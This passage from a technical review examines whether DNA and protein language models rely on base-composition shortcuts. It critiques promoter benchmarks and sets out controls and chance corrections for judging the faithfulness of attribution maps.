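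These controls show that the sequences contain enough information to solve the task. Cheng and Zhang also conclude that progress depends on better architectures, not scale. The comparison doesn't support this, because they took the rule from decades of promoter research, while the language models had to learn from raw genomes.

### How much of the AT effect is a preference for A and T

To measure the effect of composition directly, Cheng and Zhang varied the AT content of the background and kept the motifs fixed. HyenaDNA gave these average log-likelihoods, with 30 sequences per condition:

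| AT content of background | Intact | Broken | Compensated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −144.3 | −142.1 | −142.6 |
| 40% | −147.0 | −145.6 | −143.5 |
| 50% | −145.6 | −144.6 | −140.8 |
| 60% | −140.1 | −140.0 | −136.3 |
| 70% | −131.4 | −131.7 | −130.2 |
| 80% | −123.0 | −124.2 | −123.6 |

The paper describes the increase as monotonic, but all three columns fall between 30% and 40%. A simple preference for A and T wouldn't produce this dip. A likely reason for it is that skewed composition is easier to predict, whichever way it leans. If the bases are independent and a model can infer their frequencies from the sequence, its average log-likelihood per base is

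Σ p(b) ln p(b), summed over the four bases b

If a model predicts each base at its frequency in the sequence, the expected log-likelihood per base is −1.39 at 50% AT and −1.19 at 80% AT. Over 100 bases, the 80% AT sequence should score about 19 units higher even if the model has no preference for A and T. The observed increase for intact promoters was 22.7 units, so the greater predictability of skewed sequences could account for most of it.

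Comparing 30% with 70% AT removes this effect, because both are equally far from 50%. HyenaDNA still scored the AT-rich promoters higher, by 12.8 units for intact, 10.4 for broken and 12.3 for compensated promoters, so the preference for A and T is real. Scaled to the full range from 30% to 80%, the preference is about 15 units, compared with the 21 that Cheng and Zhang report.

It is also about what the human genome's base frequencies would produce. A model that always expected 59% A and T would score a 70% background higher than a 30% one by

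0.4 × 88 × ln(0.295 / 0.205) ≈ 12.8 units

where 88 is the number of bases outside the two boxes.

Base frequencies don't fully explain the scores, though. HyenaDNA scored the broken promoters of class D 1.8 units above the intact ones of class C, although the broken motif, TGTAAT, has one fewer A than the intact TATAAT. Cheng and Zhang suggest that TGTAAT is the more common of the two in the genome. If so, the model was also responding to short k-mers.

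The paper's claim that larger models have a stronger compositional bias rests on correlations between AT content and log-likelihood, which were 0.96 for Evo2-1B and 0.78 for HyenaDNA. But a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Judged by steepness, the largest model, Evo2-1B, had the weakest bias. Its log-likelihood rose by 16 units between 30% and 80% AT, compared with 21 in HyenaDNA and 24 in Caduceus.

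### Position, spacing and strand

The paper's claim that composition matters 46 times as much as position comes from dividing 21.0, the effect of raising the background from 30% to 80% AT, by 0.46, the effect of moving one UP element from position 15 to position 70. The two changes aren't comparable, because the first replaces dozens of bases and the second only moves nine. Removing the UP element altogether caused a drop of 3.7 units, about 8 times the effect of moving it.

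The denominator, a difference of 0.46, is also too uncertain to use in a ratio. The scores at each position had a standard deviation of about 4, with 30 sequences per position. If each position had its own random backgrounds, the standard error of the difference is about 1.05. The true effect could then be zero or as large as 2.5 units, so the ratio could be anything from about 8 upwards.

Evo2-1B and Caduceus scored the misplaced element higher, by 0.55 and 0.75 units. Cheng and Zhang interpret this as an inversion of the biology, but if the spread is similar, these differences are also within the noise. The results show no reliable preference for either position.

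The spacing test has the same problem. HyenaDNA's score was highest with 14 bases between the boxes instead of 17, but the averages for the 14 spacings tested differed by at most 1.68 units. With 50 sequences per spacing and a standard deviation of about 4.5, independent noise alone would typically produce a range of about 2.2. The apparent peak at 14 is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned.

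For the strand test, Cheng and Zhang compared each promoter with two altered versions. One was its reverse complement, which is the sequence as read from the other strand. Genomes have promoters on both strands, so a genomic language model should score the original and its reverse complement about equally. HyenaDNA scored the reverse complement 1.7 units higher. Caduceus, whose design treats the two strands alike, gave both almost identical scores.

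The other version is more informative because it reversed only the two boxes and left them in place, which should destroy the promoter. HyenaDNA scored the correct sequence higher in only 22 of 50 pairs. It also gave promoters with scrambled boxes nearly the same average score as intact ones (−144.0 and −143.8). This suggests that the model may never have learned these motifs, which is a more basic problem than insensitivity to their position.

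### Four of the five models learned only from human DNA

HyenaDNA had little opportunity to learn bacterial motifs because it was trained on a single human reference genome (*HyenaDNA*, 2023). Cheng and Zhang write that their Nucleotide Transformer was trained on diverse genomes, but they ran the version labeled "500M human", which was trained on the human reference genome according to *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025).

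Cheng and Zhang also describe GROVER as a bacterial model and argue that its low scores rule out unfamiliar DNA as the cause of the failures. But they cite GROVER's original paper, which is titled *DNA language model GROVER learns sequence context in the human genome*. *DART-Eval* (Patel, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) lists a closely related version of Caduceus that also learned only from human DNA. That version has 7.7 million parameters, far fewer than the 256 million that the promoter paper gives for Caduceus.

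That leaves Evo2-1B as the only one of the five models trained on bacterial genomes. It was also the only one that clearly scored natural intact promoters above natural broken ones, by 0.38 standard deviations, though this difference could partly reflect composition because the two classes contain different promoters. The other four models may have relied on base frequencies because their training data didn't include this kind of promoter. Evo2-1B's score of 0.46 on the scrambled control is therefore the benchmark's most relevant evidence of a shortcut, but it comes from one model and 50 sequences.

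*Evaluating DNA Function Understanding in Genomic Language Models Using Evolutionarily Implausible Sequences* describes a related test that rearranges larger parts. Its benchmark, Nullsettes, starts from artificial genes that work in *E. coli*, yeast or human cells. Each mutant keeps all the gene's parts but has one, such as the promoter or stop codon, moved so that the gene can't work. There are 19 rearrangements for bacterial genes and 11 for the others. A model passes on a rearrangement if it assigns significantly lower log-likelihoods to the mutants than to the originals.

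This criterion is lenient because each dataset has 1,500 original genes, so even a small average drop can be statistically significant. Still, nine of the 12 models met it for fewer than half of the rearrangements in at least one dataset. GENERanno and Evo2-7B, a larger relative of Evo2-1B, did well throughout, so some language models can detect at least gross errors in arrangement.

Nearly all the models did worse when the original gene had a low likelihood. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models match patterns rather than understand function. The same result would be expected if a model had learned a rule for promoters but failed to recognise unusual ones. Either way, an auditor should check the likelihood of the unmodified sequences before interpreting a failure.

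### Comparing motifs with scrambled copies

Patel and colleagues tested language models on human DNA, which all the models had seen in training. They took 1,443 motifs preferred by human DNA-binding proteins and inserted each into the centre of the same 100 background sequences, which were dinucleotide shuffles of real regulatory DNA. For comparison, they inserted a shuffled version of each motif into the same backgrounds. A model was correct if it gave the real motif a higher likelihood than its shuffled version.

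All six models favoured real motifs overall, but their accuracy varied widely from motif to motif. Accuracies for individual motifs were highly correlated between models, which Patel and colleagues attribute to shared training data. They suggest that the models have mainly learned motifs common in the genome. Since each pair has the same background and base composition, GC content can't explain a correct answer. But the test doesn't vary the motif's position, so it can show only that a model recognises the motif's sequence.

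The result also depended on how the researchers tested the models. They repeated the test with embeddings, checking whether the real motif moved a model's average embedding further from the plain background's embedding than the shuffled motif did. Most accuracies were between 40% and 60%, so averaging had again hidden information that the models contain.

In an easier task, the models had to score 350-base human regulatory elements above dinucleotide shuffles of the same elements. HyenaDNA scored the real element higher in 89% of the pairs, and the related version of Caduceus did so in 97%. So models from the families that failed on bacterial promoters respond to the order of bases in human DNA. They may be responding to repeats and other patterns common throughout the genome rather than to regulatory sequence, because shuffling destroys those patterns too.

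### Decoys that work as well as the motif

Researchers can run the same kind of test at many positions on models trained on laboratory measurements. In *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*, Rockenbach, Zanini and colleagues (2026) present *nemo*, a network that predicts how active a plant gene is from the DNA around its two ends. They trained it on oilseed rape and on thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), then inserted motifs from 15 families of DNA-binding proteins at every position within 500 bases of a gene's start and end, using ten moderately active genes for each family and position.

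They compared each motif with three decoys at the same position: a scrambled copy, a reversed copy and a random sequence of the same length. The first two keep the motif's composition, and the random one shows the effect of simply overwriting the original sequence. That effect mattered just downstream of where transcription starts, where almost any insertion lowered the predicted activity, probably by disrupting features that the model used.

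The decoys gave different answers for different families:

| Protein family | Effect of the real motif on predicted activity | Effect of scrambled and reversed decoys, relative to the real motif |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TCP | strong increase around the start of transcription | 8–23% |
| AP2/EREBP | increase just downstream of the start | 42–119% |

AP2/EREBP family motifs are rich in G and C, so Rockenbach and colleagues conclude that the model may be responding largely to their composition. The effect still depends on position, so a test that only moved the motif would make the effect look mechanistic. Detecting the role of composition requires a decoy at the same position.

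For a third family, C2C2-GATA, *nemo* predicted an increase only when the motif was within a few hundred bases downstream of the start, which agrees with earlier experiments on plants. This agreement is stronger evidence than a difference between motif and decoy, because it also shows that the model's rule is right. The model also predicted that motifs of the bHLH and bZIP families raise activity upstream of the start and lower it downstream. *Upstream, downstream*, a commentary on the work (Lohani and Thomas, 2026), suggests testing this last prediction in synthetic promoters.

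### Letting an optimiser design the sequences

An auditor who doesn't know which features to vary can have an optimiser search for sequences that produce a chosen prediction, then test which features of those sequences the prediction depends on. Smaruj, Kelley and Fudenberg (2026), in *Sequence design for three-dimensional genome folding using Akita Semifreddo*, did this with Akita, a network that predicts how a stretch of about 1.3 million DNA bases folds. Folded DNA often has boundaries between neighbouring regions that have little contact with each other, and these boundaries usually depend on motifs for the protein CTCF.

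The researchers took regions with no boundary and edited about 2,000 bases in the middle of each until Akita predicted one. When they added a penalty for CTCF motifs, the optimiser still produced 178 sequences with weak predicted boundaries. These sequences had become richer in G and C, so Akita might have been using base composition as a shortcut. But shuffling the designs while preserving their dinucleotide counts removed the predicted boundaries, so GC content alone wasn't enough to produce them.

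To find out what else mattered, Smaruj and colleagues ran the designs through a different network, which predicts where transcription starts. It predicted a signal more than seven times as high as before the edits. Active promoters are known to act as weak boundaries, so the designs may work through transcription.

In a second experiment, the optimiser had to remove strong boundaries without changing the CTCF motifs. The resulting sequences contained many runs of G or C. Replacing these runs with alternating G's and C's, which keeps the GC content the same, partly restored the boundaries in Akita's predictions but not in those of AlphaGenome, an independently trained network. Smaruj and colleagues conclude that the effect of the runs is specific to Akita and not biologically meaningful.

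### Renaming the amino acids

The tests so far keep composition fixed and change the arrangement. In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) do the reverse to examine how protein language models predict contacts, the pairs of amino acids that lie close together in a folded protein. Positions in contact tend to change together over evolution, and older methods such as *Potts models* detect these joint changes in an alignment of related proteins. Because language models also predict contacts accurately, many researchers assume that they use the same signal.

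Batra and Keluskar renamed the amino acids consistently throughout each alignment, so that, for example, every leucine became a lysine. This changes which letters appear, but not which positions vary together. For one type of Potts model, they prove that the predicted contacts can't change. If C is the covariance matrix of the one-hot alignment, the model uses (C + λI)⁻¹, where λ is a constant that stabilises the calculation. Renaming multiplies the alignment by a permutation matrix Q, which gives

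(QᵀCQ + λI)⁻¹ = Qᵀ(C + λI)⁻¹Q

This only reorders the entries within the block for each pair of positions. The contact score depends on the overall size of each block, which stays the same.

The next table shows what share of its original top contacts each model still predicted after renaming. The milder version replaced amino acids only with chemically similar ones, which affected 15 of the 20 types.

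| Model | Similar amino acids exchanged | All 20 renamed at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potts model | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 0.655 | 0.015 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.536 | 0.147 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.414 | 0.056 |

In the protein cytochrome c, exchanging similar amino acids changed 76 of 104 positions, and ESM-2 kept 70% of its predicted contacts. With random substitutions at the same 76 positions, it kept about 1%, so the number of altered positions doesn't explain the difference.

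A more serious objection is that renamed proteins are unlike anything in the training data. Batra and Keluskar found that ESM-2 tended to lose more contacts in sequences to which it assigned a lower likelihood. But the likelihood stopped falling once six types of amino acid had changed, while the share of contacts retained continued to fall, from 0.354 to 0.015. Unfamiliarity therefore contributes to the loss of contacts but doesn't seem to explain all of it.

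ESM-2 was also at a disadvantage because it receives a single protein, so it has no information about how positions vary together in the renamed family. It learned about joint changes only under the old names. MSA Transformer is a fairer comparison because it receives the same renamed alignment as the Potts model, and it also lost most of its contacts. This is good evidence that its predictions depend on more than joint changes. That dependence isn't necessarily a harmful shortcut, since amino acids differ chemically and a protein with random substitutions wouldn't normally fold the same way.

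### Rules for a sound design

Each comparison should use the same backgrounds in all conditions. With separate backgrounds and a standard deviation of 4, an auditor would need about 1,200 sequences per position to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 units. If the scores of sequences with the same background have a correlation of 0.9, about 120 pairs are enough. The auditor should then report the average difference within pairs and its standard error, because the share of pairs in which one condition scores higher doesn't show how large the differences are.

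Effects should also be measured over comparable ranges before one is divided by another. An UP element contains about three more A's and T's than the background it replaces. At the rate implied by HyenaDNA's scores for 30% and 70% AT, three such bases change the score by about 1.1 units. The effect of displacing one element is better compared with this change than with the 21 units from changing the whole background. Another option is to vary each feature by as much as it typically varies in natural sequences.

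A good test includes a control that should pass and one that should fail. The relative-position rule and the Potts model pass their respective tests, which shows that those tests are solvable. If ties count as half, a model of base frequencies should score 0.5 on any comparison that keeps those frequencies fixed. If it doesn't, the sequences differ in some way the designer overlooked.

Finally, the sequences should come from organisms in the model's training data, which the auditor can check in the original paper for the exact version in use. Before moving motifs around, the auditor can also confirm that the model scores real motifs above scrambled ones. If the model can't distinguish a TATAAT box from a scrambled one, a score that stays the same when the box moves doesn't show that the model has learned a shortcut instead of the mechanism.

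## Checking whether the attributions can be trusted

Suppose a model predicts accurately where a protein binds, but its attribution maps give the protein's motif almost no credit. The maps may misrepresent the model, or the model may ignore the motif. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model used, even if that was a shortcut. *Motif recovery* is the overlap between the positions an attribution ranks highest and an experimentally annotated motif. Poor recovery is evidence of poor faithfulness only if the model relies on the motif.

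The most direct check is to damage the motif and run the model again. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, replaced each motif with other bases of the same composition and, as a control, replaced an unrelated stretch of equal length. If damaging the motif lowers the prediction much more than damaging the control stretch, the model uses the motif, and an attribution map that misses it is unfaithful. If both changes have about the same effect, the prediction does not require the motif in that sequence. Because of saturation, the auditor should damage all copies of the motif at once.

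### How researchers usually check their maps

Few published studies check their attributions thoroughly. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 that use interpretability methods. A language model extracted the details from each paper, and its results agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time. Of the papers surveyed, 86% used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to judge the attribution maps, and under 3% tested them with laboratory experiments. Most showed one to three successful examples and mentioned no failures.

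Zhou and colleagues then ran their own audit on five human DNA-binding proteins. CTCF and MAX were the easy cases because they have strong motifs. They used GATA1 to test whether the methods could locate a short motif. They used SP1, which binds GC-rich sites, and TBP, which binds the AT-rich TATA box, to test whether base composition would mislead the methods.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and NTv3 to distinguish bound regions from unbound ones, then explained the predictions with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of the input. The categorical Jacobian measures how much changing one position alters the bases the model predicts at other positions.

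### How much the methods disagree

The five methods often produced different maps. Zhou and colleagues compared them by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put all positions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest average for any pair was 0.373, between in silico mutagenesis and LIME. Integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian had a correlation of −0.021.

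These correlations overstate the disagreement because most positions in a sequence are background. If two methods choose the same 20 most important positions out of 512 but otherwise order the positions at random, their rank correlation is only about 0.11.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the top 20 positions directly, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most, with an average similarity of 0.494, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. They shared about two thirds of each list, since two lists of 20 with 13 positions in common have a similarity of 13/27, or 0.48. Zhou and colleagues instead interpret 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions.

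Some disagreement is also expected because the methods measure different things. In silico mutagenesis doesn't divide up the prediction as integrated gradients does, and the categorical Jacobian doesn't attribute the binding score. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three methods of different types and treating strong disagreement as a warning. This is sensible, but it doesn't identify which map is wrong. Two maps can also agree and both be wrong if their methods use the same unsuitable reference.

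### How much overlap chance would produce

Zhou and colleagues measured motif recovery by sliding a window of the motif's length along each map and choosing the position with the highest total attribution. The score is the fraction of the motif that this window covers. With NTv3, the median score was above 0.5 for CTCF and between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX and GATA1. For SP1 and TBP, most scores were close to zero. Zhou and colleagues conclude that background composition had confounded the explanations.

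Han and Kim object that these scores have no baseline. Even an uninformative map will sometimes overlap the motif, and we can calculate the expected overlap. For a motif of length L in a sequence of length N, the window has N − L + 1 possible starting positions, which are equally likely if the map is random.

A window that starts exactly at the motif covers L bases. One that starts a single base to either side covers L − 1, and so on down to 1. If the motif isn't too close to an end of the sequence, these overlaps add up to

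L + 2 × [(L − 1) + (L − 2) + … + 1] = L²

Dividing by the number of starting positions gives the average overlap in bases, and dividing by L turns it into a fraction of the motif:

chance level = L / (N − L + 1)

For CTCF, with a 19-base motif in a 512-base sequence, the chance level is 19/494 = 0.0385. For MAX, with a 10-base motif, it is 10/503 = 0.0199. Across 268 proteins, it ranged from 0.0118 to 0.0427 because the motifs differed in length.

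The real motifs tend to lie near the middle of the sequences, so a map that always favoured the middle would do better than this. Han and Kim therefore simulated a *positional* chance level from the observed motif positions, which came to 0.0697 for CTCF and 0.0531 for TBP. Their corrected score is

corrected recovery = (recovery − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

It is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. With the positional chance levels, the calculations for CTCF and TBP are

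- CTCF: (0.586 − 0.0697) / (1 − 0.0697) = 0.555
- TBP: (0.013 − 0.0531) / (1 − 0.0531) = −0.042

The slightly negative value for TBP doesn't mean that the map avoided the motif. Han and Kim treat it as equivalent to chance. Their results for integrated gradients were:

| Protein | Motif length | Positional chance level | Recovery | Corrected recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTCF | 19 | 0.0697 | 0.586 | 0.555 |
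| GATA1 | 11 | 0.0443 | 0.502 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 10 | 0.0364 | 0.339 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 15 | 0.0531 | 0.013 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.0478 | 0.009 | −0.041 |

The paper mostly attributes these recovery scores to Han and Kim's own models, but its list of limitations says that they were read off Zhou and colleagues' plot. The first account is more likely, because repeated training runs of Han and Kim's models gave similar values.

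The difference from the earlier results comes mainly from the new models and data. Han and Kim argue that the correction overturns the earlier classification of the five proteins, since GATA1, the supposed hard case, moves ahead of MAX. But GATA1 was already ahead in the uncorrected scores, and the correction changes no score by more than about 0.055. The correction matters most for low scores. SP1's uncorrected recovery of 0.04 could be mistaken for weak success, but it is below the positional chance level.

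Han and Kim also divided Zhou and colleagues' published recovery scores by the uniform chance levels. CTCF and MAX were both at about 15 times chance, although raw recovery for MAX was about half that for CTCF. Dividing by chance gives short motifs an advantage because their chance levels are low, so the ratio can rank proteins differently from the corrected score.

Even the corrected scores can vary between training runs of the same network. GATA1 ranged from 0.271 to 0.491 over five runs, but the first three differed by only 0.009, so three runs can give a false impression of stability. MAX ranged from 0.276 to 0.326 over three runs, which leaves the order of the two proteins uncertain. SP1 and TBP scored close to zero in every run. Validation AUC hardly changed between runs and wouldn't have revealed the variation. Damaging the motif in the input sequences and testing each trained model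 on them would help show whether the model's reliance on the motif had changed or only the attribution map had.

### Whether the models needed the motif

For SP1 and TBP, Han and Kim's other checks suggest that the maps missed the motif because the models had little use for it. They compared each network with the best k-mer model and also measured how the network scored sequences without a deliberately placed motif:

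| Protein | Network's AUC minus k-mer model's AUC | Average score of real binding regions | Average score of random sequences | Shuffled binding regions minus negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTCF | 0.319 | 0.797 | 0.303 | 0.238 |
| GATA1 | 0.240 | 0.950 | 0.718 | 0.420 |
| MAX | 0.202 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.694 |
| TBP | 0.095 | 0.745 | 0.983 | 0.724 |
| SP1 | 0.094 | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.635 |

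The networks' AUCs were above 0.9 for SP1 and above 0.95 for CTCF. The k-mer model for SP1 scored 0.094 lower than the network, so its AUC was above 0.8, while the k-mer model for CTCF reached only about 0.65. As with any composition-only model, these results show only that a shortcut was available.

The other columns give more direct evidence because they come from the networks themselves. Uniformly random sequences scored 0.983 for TBP, higher than the real binding regions. Dinucleotide shuffles of those regions scored 0.724 above the negatives on average. Scores can't fall below zero, so the shuffles averaged at least 0.724, close to the real regions' 0.745. Shuffling breaks up most motifs, so the TBP network can evidently predict binding without a motif.

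GC content can't explain these results, because Han and Kim matched it between the positives and negatives. A classifier that used only GC content had an AUC between 0.522 and 0.569. But the frequencies of longer words could still differ between the classes, and the strong performance of the k-mer models shows that they did. Han and Kim's conclusion that background composition doesn't separate the classes is therefore too broad.

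One likely difference is how often C comes directly before G. Human DNA has few of these pairs, except in stretches called CpG islands, which often contain promoters. Han and Kim note that the regions around TATA boxes in their data are CpG islands. A random sequence of 512 bases contains about 32 such pairs, compared with about five in average human DNA. A network that had learned to use these pairs as a cue would give random sequences high scores. Han and Kim didn't test this explanation. Matching dinucleotide frequencies as well as GC content would remove the cue.

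MAX is an exception because random sequences scored almost as high as real binding regions, yet motif recovery was well above chance. The network may use both the motif and sequence composition. Motif recovery depends only on the highest-scoring window, so it doesn't measure how much of the prediction comes from small contributions elsewhere.

### Where the two papers agree and differ

Both papers found that attributions for SP1 and TBP almost never located the motif, and both connect this with composition. Zhou and colleagues treat the result mainly as a failure of the explanations. Han and Kim instead blame the task, arguing that a model can solve it from composition without using the motif, in which case a faithful attribution method would not highlight the motif.

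The evidence favours Han and Kim's explanation for their own models, and it probably applies to Zhou and colleagues' models too. Zhou and colleagues matched their negatives to the positives only in chromosome and length. Han and Kim measured a GC content of 58% around the binding sites of both SP1 and TBP, compared with about 41% across the human genome, so GC content was probably an additional cue for Zhou and colleagues' models. The matching GC content also means that SP1 and TBP weren't the contrasting GC-rich and AT-rich cases that Zhou and colleagues intended.

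This remains an inference because the two studies tested different models. Zhou and colleagues' main recovery results come from NTv3, while Han and Kim fine-tuned HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 and used only integrated gradients. Scoring shuffled sequences with Zhou and colleagues' NTv3 models would be a simple way to settle the question.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Most tests of faithfulness don't need an annotated motif. A *deletion test* masks the highest-ranked positions first and tracks how quickly the prediction falls. An *insertion test* starts from a fully masked input and restores those positions first. Sarpong and Commey describe two simpler versions: *comprehensiveness*, the drop in the prediction after removing the top features, and *sufficiency*, the drop when only those features remain. They also note that checking whether the attributions add up to the right total isn't useful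 for complete methods, which pass automatically.

Zhou and colleagues masked bases with N, the symbol for an unknown base, and summarised each test by the area under the prediction curve. A small area means that masking lowered the prediction quickly. With NTv3, integrated gradients had the smallest area for most of the proteins. For SP1 and TBP, the areas were close to 1 for every method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably found the features behind these predictions.

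A curve can also be flat when the attributions are correct but the evidence is spread over the whole sequence. In a 512-base sequence with 58% GC, 297 bases are G or C. If each of these adds 0.02 to the logit and the sequence has a logit of 3, masking any 20 of them lowers the logit by only 0.4 and the predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.93. No ranking could produce a steeper drop at this stage.

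#### A fully masked sequence can still look positive

A deletion test assumes that the prediction becomes negative once all the evidence is gone. Han and Kim's CTCF model violated this assumption, since an input made only of N's still scored 0.596. As positions were masked, the score fell from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 positions but then rose to 0.767 after 128, so the N's were evidently acting as evidence for binding.

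Han and Kim also deleted positions in random order and expressed the advantage of the attribution's order in standard deviations:

| Protein | Score of a fully masked input | Advantage over random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CTCF | 0.596 | −0.13 |
| SP1 | 0.200 | 1.02 |
| TBP | 0.187 | 1.19 |
| GATA1 | 0.060 | 1.39 |
| MAX | 0.032 | 2.32 |

For SP1 and TBP, masking the positions that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the prediction clearly faster than masking random ones. This is good evidence that the maps were at least partly faithful, because the highlighted positions affected the predictions even though they weren't in the motif. CTCF, by contrast, had the best motif recovery and the worst deletion result.

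But the advantage increases steadily as the masked score falls, so the differences between proteins may mostly reflect how far the prediction can fall. The random control also scatters its N's, interrupting many parts of the sequence, while the top-ranked positions often cluster in a motif. This might explain why 32 random N's lowered the CTCF prediction to 0.401, further than the 32 top-ranked ones did. Masking randomly placed blocks of similar size would be a fairer control.

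#### The replacement affects which method wins

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the best one in a deletion test depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. They proved that this happens even in linear models. Replacing a feature with zero changes a linear model's output by the feature's weight times its value, which favours gradient times input. If random noise is added instead, the change in output doesn't depend on the feature's original value, so the plain gradient does best.

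They also found that, for most of the replacements, their classifier still made confident predictions when the replacement filled the whole image, much as the CTCF model did for N's. Replacements that removed more information tended to make the images less like the training data. Insertion tests gave more stable rankings, but they begin with the least realistic inputs. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so the stable rankings aren't necessarily accurate.

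For DNA, Kurth and colleagues compared replacing bases with an unknown symbol, a random base or the complementary base (swapping A with T and C with G). Random bases can accidentally recreate a pattern. Complementary bases leave GC content unchanged, which limits their use in a composition audit. A model that uses only GC content would show no drop, however many bases the auditor replaced, so a clear drop has to come from something other than GC content. As a check, Kurth and colleagues also masked the least important positions first, which should have little effect.

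#### Masking can change the tokens

For models that read tokens, masking single bases also changes how the model divides up the rest of the sequence. Han and Kim measured this in DNABERT-2, using random 512-base sequences:

| Masked bases | Average number of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 112 |
| 20 | 142 |
| 50 | 186 |
| 100 | 253 |
| 300 | 446 |

Part of any drop in the prediction may therefore come from the change in tokenization. HyenaDNA doesn't have this problem because it reads one base at a time, so deletion curves for the two models aren't directly comparable. Kurth and colleagues avoided the problem by masking whole tokens in DNABERT-2 and single bases in a convolutional network, masking the same number of bases in each round.

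Auditors should score a fully masked input before running any deletion test. If the score is still positive, they can mask with a different replacement or insert the suspected feature into neutral backgrounds instead.

### Combining the tests

Motif recovery, motif damage and shuffling test different things, so the combined results are more informative than any one alone. In the following table, "damage" means replacing every copy of the motif with bases of the same composition, and "shuffles" are dinucleotide shuffles of positive sequences.

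| Motif recovery | Effect of damage | Score of shuffles | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| above chance | large drop | low | The model uses the motif and the map reflects this. |
| above chance | large drop | high | The model uses both the motif and composition. |
| near chance | large drop | low or high | The map is missing something the model uses. |
| near chance | little change | high | The model relies on composition, and the map may be faithful. |
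| near chance | little change | low | The model uses some other pattern that depends on order. |
| above chance | little change | low or high | The map gives the motif too much credit, or another pattern can replace it. |

Han and Kim's results for SP1 and TBP best fit the fourth row, and the shuffles are the strongest evidence for this. If results fit the third row, the auditor should try another reference or attribution method. When shuffles score high, real sequences of matching composition can help confirm the result.

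### Simulated sequences with known rules

Researchers can test an attribution method on simulated data before relying on it, because they decide which positions determine the label. *seqgra* (Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford, 2022) presents software that generates sequences from written rules, trains networks on them and compares the attributions with the rules. A rule can require a certain motif, or a certain order or distance between motifs. The software marks each position as part of the rule or the background, but the network never receives these marks.

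Krismer and colleagues also showed that the same attribution method can give good maps for one network and poor ones for another. They trained two networks on real binding data for SOX2 and POU5F1, two proteins that bind next to each other. One network had convolutional filters wide enough to cover both motifs, and the other was fully connected, with no built-in way to recognise a motif in different places. Integrated gradients placed almost all the importance on the motifs for the convolutional network, but not for the fully connected one. The fully connected network also predicted less accurately, so its poor maps may well have been faithful to the network.

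The rules of a simulation determine which positions matter for the label, but a network may find another way to predict it, as this example shows. Motif recovery therefore tests faithfulness only if the network predicts well and the motif is the only useful cue. Prakash and colleagues came close to this by removing the difference in GC content between the classes in their simulated sequences. An easy simulation can also make a method look better than it is. Prakash and colleagues found that GradCAM, a method from image recognition, did poorly on their data although it had done well on a simpler simulation.

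Researchers can test whether a method detects a compositional shortcut by creating one deliberately with the seqgra software, which can give each class its own base frequencies. They could train one network on data where only composition separates the classes, another where only a motif does, and a third where both do. A useful attribution procedure should distinguish between the first two networks. The third is harder to judge because nobody knows in advance how much it will use each cue, but researchers can find out by testing it on sequences that combine the motif of one class with the composition of the other.

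*inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2026) is another useful program for making such sequences. It inserts motifs into real or simulated DNA at chosen positions and spacings, and records where each one went. It can also mask or move motifs already present. Ferenc and colleagues used the language model HyenaDNA, among other measures, to check how realistic the simulated sequences were. GC-rich sequences seemed the most realistic, while adding motifs made no significant difference. HyenaDNA's measure of realism may therefore reflect composition more than regulatory function. For shuffles that preserve k-mer counts, Ferenc and colleagues recommend making the backgrounds with other software and importing them.

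Larger simulations suggest that networks can usually learn motifs when the data require it. *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?* (2025) reports results for more than 1,000 simulated sets of rules. Most types of network could learn both motifs and their interactions, and a single convolutional layer was enough to discover motifs. But reading motifs from a network's early layers and finding them with gradients gave overlapping, not identical, sets. One likely reason is that the first layer may learn only parts of motifs, depending on filter size and pooling, and later layers then assemble them, as Koo and Eddy (2019) found in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*. The model may therefore have learned a motif even if it is missing from the first layer.

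*Learning and interpreting the gene regulatory grammar in a deep learning framework* describes simulations in which networks learned combinations of binding sites when the training data were carefully defined. These results don't guarantee that networks learn the same rules from real data, and the paper advises caution in many common situations. Real negatives may differ from positives in so many ways that a network can separate them without learning the combination.

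A compromise is to add known features to real data. Reynolds and Pan (2025) did this in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, using networks that predict people's height from more than half a million genetic variants. They added artificial variants with known effects to measure how many the attributions found, and an equal number with no effect to measure false alarms. Their networks took a table of variants as input instead of a DNA sequence, but a similar test should work for sequences. Researchers could insert one artificial motif mainly into positive sequences and another equally often into both classes, leaving the rest of each sequence with the composition and hidden biases of real DNA. After training, they could check that damaging the first motif changes the model's predictions. If it does, a faithful method should assign high attribution to the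 first motif and little to the second.

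## Finding word-level shortcuts in text models

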